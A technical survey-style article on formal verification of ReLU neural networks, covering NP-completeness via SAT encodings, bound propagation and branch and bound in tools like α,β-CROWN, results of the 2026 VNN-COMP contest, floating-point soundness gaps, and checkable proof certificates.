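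Wu and colleagues report that Marabou came second in the 2023 verification contest and first among tools that ran without a graphics processor. Marabou was not in the 2026 contest. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on fast bounds and splitting, but Ladner and colleagues note that it still uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks.

### A Boolean formula as a network

No known complete verifier is fast on every network, and there is a strong theoretical reason for this. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate whose length and checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

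Deciding whether some allowed input violates the property is NP-complete for ReLU networks. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that this argument didn't show that the real numbers making up the input could be written down briefly. The activation pattern is a safer certificate because it takes only one bit per unit, and once it is fixed, a computer can quickly check whether the remaining linear problem has a solution.

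To show that the question is as hard as anything in NP, we can turn a Boolean formula into a network. Deciding whether a formula has a satisfying choice of true and false is the classic NP-complete problem, known as SAT. Take two variables, a and b, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and this formula:

(a or b) and (not a or not b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b).

Each clause in the formula becomes a unit that outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The four units are relu(1 − a − b), relu(a + b − 1), relu(b − a) and relu(a − b). Every assignment of true (1) or false (0) to a and b makes exactly one clause false, so the formula has no solution. But the network's inputs can also be fractions, and at a = b = 0.5 all four units output 0.

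The construction in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) excludes fractions by requiring a − relu(2a − 1) = 0 for each variable a. Between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at the two ends, and at 0.5 it is 0.5. One output of the network can add up the clause units and the other these expressions. The formula then has a solution exactly when both outputs can be 0.

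For a formula with c clauses and v variables, the network has one hidden layer of c + 2v units, or eight in this example. A complete verifier that was fast on all such networks would therefore solve SAT quickly. The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 contest consists of networks of this kind. Ladner and colleagues explain that the right answer to a query is generally unknown in advance. For these networks, an ordinary SAT solver can find it from the formula, so the benchmark is also useful for catching wrong answers.

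A violated property always has a short certificate, but one that holds may not, because deciding whether a property holds is co-NP-complete and most researchers believe that such problems do not always have short proofs. Certificates like Marabou's can therefore become very large as the network grows.

### Harder questions

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies questions by whether they concern some input or all inputs, and by whether the weights are fixed.

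| Question about a ReLU network | What it ranges over | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Can an allowed input violate the property? | some input | NP-complete |
| Is the output monotone in one input? | all pairs of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Can a trigger force the same label on every image? | some trigger, all images | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can small errors in the weights produce a forbidden output? | some weights, some input | ∃ℝ-complete |
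| Is the output safe despite any such errors? | all weights, all inputs | ∀ℝ-complete |

In a backdoor attack, someone who supplies training data can teach a network to behave normally except when an image contains a certain small patch, called the trigger. An ordinary verifier can check one proposed trigger against all images, but finding a trigger still requires searching through the possible ones. Wurm proves that no method can replace this search with a modest number of calls to an ordinary verifier, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

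The proof assumes that each value in the trigger comes from a finite list. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse search over continuous values, and Wurm shows that this can produce false alarms. In his example, a network encodes a formula and the trigger sets one variable. The values 0 and 1 are both harmless, but at 0.5 the variable and its negation both count as false, and the network looks backdoored. He suggests that this may be why scanners sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. This explanation is doubtful for ordinary images, because a pixel with 256 levels can take a value very close to 0.5, which would be a usable trigger in his example.

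Errors in the weights, which can come from flipped bits in memory or analog chips that store weights imprecisely, make verification harder because the solver must treat the weights as unknowns. As with training, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a polynomial has a real root (∃ℝ-complete). Wurm proves this even for very small errors and for networks without ReLUs, for which ordinary verification is a single linear problem. A compact MILP encoding is therefore unlikely to exist. The proof relies on some weights being used in two places, as in convolutional layers, and the case where every weight is used only once remains open.

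### Other activations and quantised networks

The basic question stays in NP for any activation made of finitely many linear pieces, such as a step function or leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero), because the certificate only has to record which piece each unit is on. Curved activations are harder. Wurm cites earlier results that verifying networks with the usual S-shaped functions, such as the sigmoid, is at least as hard as the polynomial root problem. Marabou handles sigmoids by enclosing the curve between straight lines and tightening them wherever they allow a false counterexample.

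Quantised networks store and compute numbers with a fixed number of bits, often eight. This makes the set of inputs finite, but *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the basic question remains NP-complete. The SAT construction still works because it needs only simple weights such as 1 and ½.

An earlier result suggested that quantised networks were harder to verify. It showed that the problem was PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a very long time. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the difference to specifications that refer to individual bits, but their own results show that the problem stays NP-complete even with such specifications if the network is already stored in its final number format. The problem becomes harder when the number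 of bits is a separate part of the input, because a width of one million takes only seven digits to write down but gives each number a million bits. The distinction matters little in practice at widths of 8, 16 or 32 bits.

### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and nobody trains a network to encode a SAT formula. If the hard examples depended on exact relationships between weights that any small change would break, trained networks would be unlikely to be as hard to check.

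Soltanalian proved that this hope fails in general. He added random noise of about 0.0005 to every weight of networks that encode formulas in which either all clauses can be true at once or every assignment of values makes at least a tenth of them false. The difference in output between these two cases and the combined effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, but at this noise level the difference is large enough that the right answer almost never changes. No complete verifier can therefore be fast on average for every network disturbed in this way, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. But these networks still encode formulas, and Soltanalian says the result does not predict running times on trained networks. It also does not rule out fast methods for networks that are monotone, have a fixed number of inputs, or have few units that the bounds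 leave undecided.

Solver running times vary widely, even on a single trained network. Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five inputs. At one input, Reluplex took 14,560 seconds to prove robustness for changes of up to 0.1, but 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01. At another input, the proof for 0.1 took 863 seconds.

A likely reason is that fewer units can switch between on and off in a smaller region. Within 0.125 of (0.5, 0.25), both units of N are always on, so the solver needs no 0/1 variables. Within 0.25 of that point, the second unit can switch off, and on the whole square both can. Albarghouthi notes that developers can also train a network so that most of its units are always on or always off for the inputs in question.

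A small network can still be hard to verify: Reluplex could not resolve property 7 on a network with 300 units. The number of undecided units usually predicts running time better than network size does, and a verifier can estimate that number from the bounds l and u before it begins to search.

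## Bounding and splitting to check larger networks

The bounds l and u on a unit's input help to predict how long a search will take. A bound on the output itself can make the search unnecessary, because a low enough upper bound proves the property. Verifiers for larger networks start with such bounds, which are quick to compute but often too loose, and split the problem into cases only where they have to.

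### Three attempts at N ≤ 2.5

Interval arithmetic is the bounding method that needs the least computation. It computes a range for each unit and combines the ranges as if the units were independent. The unit-by-unit check that gave N ≤ 4 used this method, and that bound is too loose to prove N ≤ 2.5.

A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. For inputs between −2 and 2, the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph gives relu(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding this up for the two units gives

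N ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound is tighter because x2 cancels. This cancellation is lost in interval arithmetic, which turns both sums into ranges before adding them. But the tighter bound of 3 is still more than 2.5.

The third attempt splits the problem on whether the first unit is on or off. A unit with a known state needs no relaxation, so the verifier uses the line only for undecided units.

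| Case | Upper bound on N | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| first unit off | (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | 2 | proved |
| first unit on | x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | 3 | split again |
| both units on | 2·x1 | 2 | proved |
| first on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |

The proof needs three final cases, or leaves, while the hand proof needed four, because the verifier didn't have to split on the second unit when the first was off. This reduction grows with the size of the network. If a verifier proves a case after fixing 10 units out of 300, it has covered up to 2^290 activation patterns at once.

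### Carrying lines back to the input

CROWN is the standard algorithm for computing linear bounds in a deep network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe it as a backward pass, from the output to the inputs. For an upper bound, it works like this:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
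2. Replace each undecided unit with a line. If its weight is positive, use the line above the ReLU, u·(z − l)/(u − l). If its weight is negative, use a line below it, α·z, where α is between 0 and 1.
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum of the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest.

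The lines in step 2 depend on l and u, so the verifier first needs bounds for every hidden unit. It gets them by running the same procedure from each hidden unit, starting with the earliest layers. Interval arithmetic would be quicker, but its errors multiply with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for some of the hidden units in three networks that classify MNIST digits. With two layers, the final bounds matched CROWN's up to rounding. With four layers, they differed from CROWN's by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792, which made them useless.

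Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line below the ReLU, but the best value depends on the input region. For a lower bound on N, setting α = 1 for both units gives 2·x1, which falls to −2 on the square, while α = 0 gives 0, the true minimum. If x1 is at least 0.5, α = 0 still gives 0, but α = 1 gives 1, which is now the true minimum. CROWN chooses each slope by a fixed rule. A later version, α-CROWN, treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent, using repeated small adjustments like those in training. Every setting along the way gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any point.

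### Branch and bound

The procedure in the table is called branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual algorithm. The verifier keeps a queue of unproved cases, starting with only the original problem. It takes a case from the queue, computes a bound and drops the case if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit and adds two cases to the queue, one with the unit on and one with it off. If the queue empties, the property holds. If every unit in a case is fixed and the bound still doesn't prove the property, the network is linear there, so an exact check settles the case.

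A split also restricts the inputs, and the bound should reflect this. When the first unit is on, N is at least x1 + x2. Over the whole square, that expression has a minimum of −2 at (−1, −1), but this point is outside the case because the first unit is off there. β-CROWN accounts for the restriction with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Because x1 + x2 is never negative in this case, subtracting β·(x1 + x2) cannot raise the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the two terms cancel and the bound rises from −2 to 0. The verifier adjusts the β values and the slopes together by gradient steps.

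A verifier could instead enforce the split exactly by solving a linear problem for every case. But linear solvers such as simplex run poorly on graphics processors (GPUs) because they take many small steps, each depending on the last. Multipliers reduce the work to matrix multiplications and gradient steps, which a GPU can do for many cases at once. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the software library behind the verifier α,β-CROWN can process up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one batch.

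The choice of unit to split matters a great deal, so verifiers typically estimate how much each candidate would tighten the bound. With α,β-CROWN, a split can make the bound slightly worse, because the verifier adjusts its slopes afresh for each case. Ren and colleagues recorded the search trees for five image classifiers. For four of the classifiers, the bound never got worse along at least 97% of the paths from the original problem to a leaf. For the fifth, the figure was 72%.

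Their tool, BMiner, uses this near-regularity to save time. Along most paths, the cases fail up to some depth and succeed from there on, so checking every case in turn is wasteful. BMiner instead fixes several units at once to jump to a deeper case. If that case fails, BMiner skips the ones in between, which would almost certainly have failed too. If it succeeds, a binary search finds the earliest case on the path that also succeeds. On 500 problems, this cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

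Another improvement is to discard inputs for which the bound already proves the property. The relaxation gave N ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so only the strip with x1 between 0.5 and 1 is left. There, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, so the line above each ReLU drops to 0.8·(z + 0.5), and N is at most 0.8·(2·x1 + 1) ≤ 2.4. This proves the property without splitting on any unit. The α,β-CROWN team added a technique of this kind in 2025. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the team estimates that it can more than halve the running time when checking stability certificates for controllers.

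Verifiers can split input ranges instead of unit states. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. The verifier PyRAT splits on inputs for small problems and on units for larger ones. Cutting the square into boxes would prove N ≤ 2.5 but, with these relaxations, never N ≤ 2. The box at the corner (1, 1), however small, contains points on both sides of the diagonal x1 = x2, so the second unit stays undecided and the bound stays slightly above 2. The three leaves in the table prove N ≤ 2 exactly.

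### The limit of relaxing each unit separately

Adjusting the slopes cannot bring the first bound on N below 3. At the input (1, 0), both sums equal 1 and both units output 1, but the line above the ReLU allows each unit to output up to 1.5. A lower line would not stay above the ReLU, because this one already touches it at both ends of its range. Therefore, no method that relaxes the two units one at a time, with the same l and u, can give a bound below 3. This includes the linear problem that a MILP solver starts from.

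A tighter bound has to relate the two units to each other. If y1 and y2 are their outputs, the inequality y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 1 holds at every point of the square and immediately proves N ≤ 2. Such an inequality, called a cutting plane, removes part of the relaxation without excluding any values the network can produce. Useful cutting planes are hard to find because a network with 300 units has 44,850 pairs of units and about 4.5 million triples, and most of them give inequalities that don't tighten the bound.

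The α,β-CROWN team's method BICCOS gets cutting planes from the search itself. Once the verifier has proved the case in which the first unit of N is off, any counterexample must have that unit on. In a larger network, if the verifier finds that a proof deep in one branch relied on only two splits, say unit 3 on and unit 7 off, it can rule out that combination in every other branch too. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, does something similar with a technique from SAT solvers, recording failed combinations to avoid trying them again.

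### Comparing two runs

Bounds need more care when a property compares two runs, as monotonicity and global robustness do. Suppose the inputs to two runs of N differ by at most δ in each coordinate. Bounding each run separately shows only that both outputs lie between 0 and 3, and therefore differ by at most 3, however small δ is.

A better method tracks the difference between the two runs through the network. Let D1 be the difference between the two inputs to the first unit, and D2 the difference for the second. Both lie between −2δ and 2δ. If D1 is positive, the unit's output rises by between 0 and D1, and a line above this bounds the rise by (D1 + 2δ)/2 whatever the sign of D1. Adding the two units bounds the difference in N by 3δ. The true maximum is 2δ, and splitting on the sign of D1 and then of D2 proves this in three cases. The arithmetic is the same as in the table, with every number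 multiplied by δ.

In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present SABRE, which splits on these differences. They tested it on 817 global robustness problems for ACAS Xu and four image classifiers. An existing tool that computes bounds without splitting settled 115 of them. Of the rest, SABRE settled 204, while two versions that split on single units in one run settled 93 and 98. The gap was widest on ACAS Xu, where SABRE settled 67 problems and the other two versions settled 12 and 9. Choosing the differences at random reduced SABRE's 67 to 44.

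On CIFAR-10 images, however, SABRE settled fewer problems than either version (23 against 28 and 31). It did worst when the two inputs had to be very close together and overtook the others as the permitted distance grew. SABRE is also incomplete, because a positive D1 does not determine how much the unit's output changes, so a case can remain unproved after SABRE has split on every difference. Together with the tool that ran first, it left 498 of the 817 problems open, with time limits of seven minutes to two hours.

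The 2026 verification contest included a test with 50 queries on pairs of ACAS Xu networks with different weights. α,β-CROWN answered all 50, proving 46 and finding counterexamples for 4, and the next best tool answered 40. In the monotonicity test for ACAS Xu, all 50 properties were false and four tools found every counterexample, so the test gives little evidence of how well they can prove monotonicity.

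### The 2026 contest

VNN-COMP runs every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with or without a GPU as the developers prefer. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150, and running out of time costs nothing. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as safeNLP, which has 1,080. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries, for a maximum score of 2,400. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools, including these:

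| Tool | Place | Score | Queries solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 5 | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Its team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, but this does not explain the win, because it had the top score on all 17 of the others. Most of the points it missed were on one of its own benchmarks, which asks about small vision transformers (image classifiers built like language models). It proved 123 of those 200 queries, while ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200. The designers had removed most of the queries with counterexamples, so this benchmark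 would rarely expose a false proof.

SuperSimple, a baseline that does no splitting, gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison is not quite fair, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and some benchmark designers had filtered out the queries that CROWN alone can prove. But even on ACAS Xu, where the networks are tiny, it proved 54 properties while the leading tools proved 139.

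The runner-up, Vibecheck, was largely the work of AI coding tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, adjustable slopes, MILP solving and a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers describe as "maybe new". Most of these methods were already published, so the result is better evidence that AI tools can assemble and tune known techniques than that they can invent better ones. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the main track, but false proofs in the contest are usually caught only when another tool finds a counterexample. Its record is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than certificates that a separate program could check.

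### Why a large network can be easy

VGG16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the contest's properties for it, and the next three tools proved 15 or 16. Another benchmark, on the stability of a small drone's controller, uses a network listed with only 275 parameters. The top two tools proved 68 properties there, and no other tool proved any, not even PyRAT, which proved 15 on VGG16.

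The VGG16 queries are easier than the network's size suggests because some of them change very little of the input. They range from altering a single pixel to altering all 150,528 input values. If one pixel changes, most units in the first layer are unaffected and many later units receive almost the same input as before, so few units are undecided. The drone queries cover a whole ring of states around the target, so more units can switch.

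The ReluSplitter benchmark makes existing queries harder by rewriting the network so that it has more undecided units but computes exactly the same function. For example, a unit that is always on outputs z, which equals relu(z − 1) − relu(1 − z) + 1. If z can be above or below 1, the rewritten version has two undecided units where the original had none. The top two tools still solved all 120 queries, but PyRAT solved 94 and a tool called Bright solved 82.

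Training also affects how hard a network is to check, though not always as intended. In a benchmark chosen to include hard cases, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 queries on networks trained to be easy to certify.

### Using several GPUs

Verifiers can still run out of GPU memory on large networks. CROWN has to store the weights and, for each layer, a matrix of the coefficients it carries back to the input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting this data between two GPUs, both borrowed from the training of large models.

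Tensor parallelism gives each GPU half of the weights and half of the coefficients. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks, the GPUs would have to exchange data constantly to compute CROWN's bounds for the hidden units, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for those units instead. This caused the errors of up to 792. The bounds were still sound, but far too loose to prove much.

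The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights among the GPUs. The GPUs reassemble each layer's weights just before using them and delete the full copy afterwards. This doesn't change the arithmetic, so the bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU. The method reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks when the verifier computed bounds without splitting.

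With branch and bound, adding a second GPU did not reduce the peak memory used on each GPU. For a six-layer MNIST network, the peak was 1,537 megabytes on one GPU and 1,541 on each of two. The weights took up 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes took up about 1,500, because the verifier stores separate slopes for every case in a batch. On a much larger image classifier, the slopes also took up more memory than the weights, and the second GPU again saved no memory.

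These experiments used only two GPUs and aimed to save memory, not time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs, and that a faster search would require giving each GPU its own share of the cases. Even then, the number of cases can double with every undecided unit, so doubling the number of GPUs may allow only one more split along each path.

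## Why a proof may not hold for the network as it runs

The proofs so far treat N as a function on exact real numbers. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Most verifiers prove statements about the exact function, so a proof can be correct and still not hold for the network as it runs. A verifier is also a large program, and a bug can make it output "proved" when the property is false even in exact arithmetic.

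### Sums that depend on their order

In double precision, which uses 64 bits per number and keeps about 16 digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The difference can be much larger when big numbers cancel. Double precision has no number between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, so adding 1 to 2^53 has no effect:

- (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
- (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

The result of a calculation also depends on its precision. In single precision (32 bits), the default in the main machine-learning libraries, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0, but in double precision it is 1.

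Every unit of a network adds up products, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users specify the precision in a query, but ONNX files do not contain enough detail to determine the rest of the arithmetic, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out. Some researchers therefore verify the C code that runs the network instead of the network file.

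In single precision, N's output still never exceeds 2 on the square, because the rounding errors are too small to raise it to the next representable number above 2.

### Why bounding the exact output is not enough

A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own calculations by outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that outward rounding does not make the verifier sound for the deployed network.

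For example, suppose the verifier computes the three-number sum as (2^53 − 2^53) + 1. No step needs rounding, so its interval is [1, 1], which is right for the exact sum. A device that computes (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 outputs 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had followed the device's order, it would have rounded 2^53 + 1 down to 2^53 and up to 2^53 + 2. The resulting interval, [0, 2], contains both the exact sum and the device's output.

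A verifier that knows the device's precision and order of operations can compute sound bounds by using the same precision and order. When the order varies, the verifier can get a safe lower bound by using the order that gives the smallest output. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard and show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find it.

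They also tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, on networks they had designed to behave differently in different computing environments. One network classified 98.11% of the MNIST test digits correctly in one precision and 0.11% in another. Every verifier missed the bad behaviour of at least two of the networks. For one of these two, the bad behaviour was possible in principle but did not appear in any environment they tried.

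These networks were malicious, so the result is little evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers. He found some, but only for input changes of at most about two millionths. At the usual sizes (0.141 to 0.3), his search found no counterexample to any certificate. When he assumed an attacker who controls the weights, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 370 on CIFAR-10. The exact-arithmetic certifier he was testing could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals. Rounding is therefore less of a concern for a user who trained the network than for one who downloaded it from an unknown source.

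### What the remedies cost

Outward rounding is slow on ordinary processors because the program must keep switching the rounding mode. PyTorch, which many verifiers use on GPUs, does not let programs control the mode. PyRAT, for example, guarantees sound rounding only in its CPU version. Outward rounding can also make bounds too loose to be useful. Murray tested GPUPoly, part of the verifier ERAN, which accounts for rounding on a GPU. In single precision it certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers. Even after he modified it to allow for less rounding error than strict soundness requires, it lost most of the certificates it issues when assuming exact arithmetic on three of them.

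Murray's own method adds an allowance for rounding to a robustness check that takes little computation. The check uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. For N, this constant is 2 when changes are measured by straight-line distance. At (0.5, 0.25), N is 1, which is 0.5 below the alarm threshold of 1.5, so the alarm stays silent for any input change shorter than 0.25.

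Suppose rounding can shift N's output by up to 0.01. The exact output at (0.5, 0.25) may be 0.01 closer to the threshold than the computed one, and at a nearby input the computed output may be 0.01 closer than the exact one. The check must subtract both errors, so it becomes 0.5 − 2ε − 0.02 > 0, which certifies changes shorter than 0.24. Using a larger Lipschitz constant instead of subtracting 0.02 would not work, because rounding can shift the output no matter how close the two inputs are.

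The method computes the allowance layer by layer. It multiplies the error from the previous layer by the most that the current layer can amplify it, then adds the current layer's own worst-case rounding error. This bound holds regardless of the order in which a unit's products are added, so it avoids the problem that caused the verifiers above to fail, but it assumes a known precision and standard rounding. If the user can run the network in double precision before deployment, the certifier can replace some worst-case figures with measurements.

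The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
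| EMNIST, 62 characters | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy, but the 62-character network, which has the same architecture, loses less than one point. Murray attributes the difference to the size of the inputs, because the rounding allowance grows with input size. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 200 times as large as the change being certified, compared with 35 times for the 62-character task.

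Each certificate takes a few milliseconds, after at most a few minutes of preparation per network. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and it covers only fully connected networks with activations that need no rounding, such as ReLU. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but not the Python program that applies it.

Constraint solving with rigorous intervals is a more general remedy. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) presents JET, a solver that stores an interval for every variable and narrows the intervals with outward rounding, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. As in the Reluplex example, the query N ≥ 2.5 requires each unit to output at least 0.5. So x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0.5 and, since x1 is at most 1, x2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Neither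 unit can now exceed 1.5, so each must output at least 1, which forces x2 to be 0. But then neither unit can exceed 1, so N cannot reach 2.5. If narrowing does not settle a query, JET splits an input interval in half and tries again.

Tsao and Talbot tried JET on nine queries from the SAT ReLU benchmark, with five minutes for each. It solved two and ran out of time on the rest. PyRAT's sound CPU version solved one. Marabou, which does not control rounding in this way, found six counterexamples and gave no wrong answers. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each gave false proofs for two queries when their separate searches for counterexamples were switched off. Rounding may have caused these errors, but the experiment does not rule out ordinary bugs. α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 contest, where its counterexample search was on.

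### Wrong answers in the 2026 contest

Ladner and colleagues list the following incorrect results for the main track of VNN-COMP 2026. The other five tools had none.

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The count includes "violated" answers given without a valid counterexample, so not all of these are false proofs. Agate is an early implementation by one developer, David Shriver, who reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples Agate wrote out.

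The table may also omit false proofs. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and answers "proved" if that range contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The contest still credited 204 of them. Many of the properties were probably true, but SobolBox had not proved them.

Benchmarks with known answers, such as SAT ReLU, can expose more errors. *SoundnessBench* (2024) instead plants counterexamples. Each network is trained to be wrong at a few chosen inputs and robustly right almost everywhere else, so that standard attacks don't find the planted errors and the verifier has to attempt a proof. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

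Kaulen and colleagues note that every query in the 2025 contest version had a counterexample, so any "proved" answer probably meant a bug. But a planted counterexample helps only if the scoring uses it. Under the 2026 rules, a tool lost points for a false proof only when some tool produced a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore scoring against known answers.

### What counts as a counterexample

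Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. For example, the property N ≤ 2 holds on the square, but if x1 may be 1.0001, N can reach 2.0002. One tool could then prove the property while another "refuted" it, and the rules would accept both results.

In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ignored the tool's reported output and recomputed it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the recomputed output also violated the property exactly, they accepted the counterexample as correct and counted it against any tool that had answered "proved". If the output missed a violation by no more than 10^-4, they put the counterexample in a separate class that earned full points but could not be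 used against other tools.

The input (1, 0) would fall into this class for N ≤ 2, because its output is exactly 2. A tool could therefore still earn points for "refuting" a true property, but it would no longer lose points for a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is itself a floating-point result, so the classification of borderline cases can depend on how the reference program runs the network.

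### Proofs that a small program can check

When a verifier answers "violated", it gives an input that anyone can test, but it normally gives no evidence for a "proved" answer. Verifying the verifier itself would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), because a mature verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that verifiers instead write out a proof record that a simpler program, the proof checker, can examine, so that only the checker has to be trustworthy.

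Marabou's certificates, the trees of splits described earlier, are records of this kind. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains that each leaf holds one multiplier for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results. If the sum cannot equal zero within the variables' bounds, the case is impossible. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear problem at a leaf has no solution.

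Let y1 and y2 be the outputs of the two units and o the output of N. The equation o − y1 − y2 = 0 always holds, y1 − x1 − x2 = 0 holds when the first unit is on, and y2 − x1 + x2 = 0 holds when the second is on. The record for the query N ≥ 2.5 needs three leaves.

| Leaf | Multipliers | Resulting equation | Smallest possible left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| first unit off | 1, 0, 0 | o − y1 − y2 = 0 | 2.5 − 0 − 2 = 0.5 |
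| first on, second off | 1, 0, 0 | o − y1 − y2 = 0 | 2.5 − 2 − 0 = 0.5 |
| both on | 1, 1, 1 | o − 2·x1 = 0 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |

The record must also justify any bound that the query does not state, such as y2 ≤ 2. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls the steps that derive such bounds lemmas, and they can make splits unnecessary. For example, once the record shows that each unit must output at least 0.5, both units are on and the last row is the whole proof.

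The checker goes through the tree and repeats this arithmetic at every leaf. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that the checker never needs to divide, which makes it less prone to rounding errors than the verifier. If rounding errors made the verifier wrongly report "unsatisfiable", the check fails at some leaf and the user gets a warning. A warning can also mean that the verifier's answer was right but the record was faulty. Marabou includes its own checker, and researchers have since built one that is formally proved correct.

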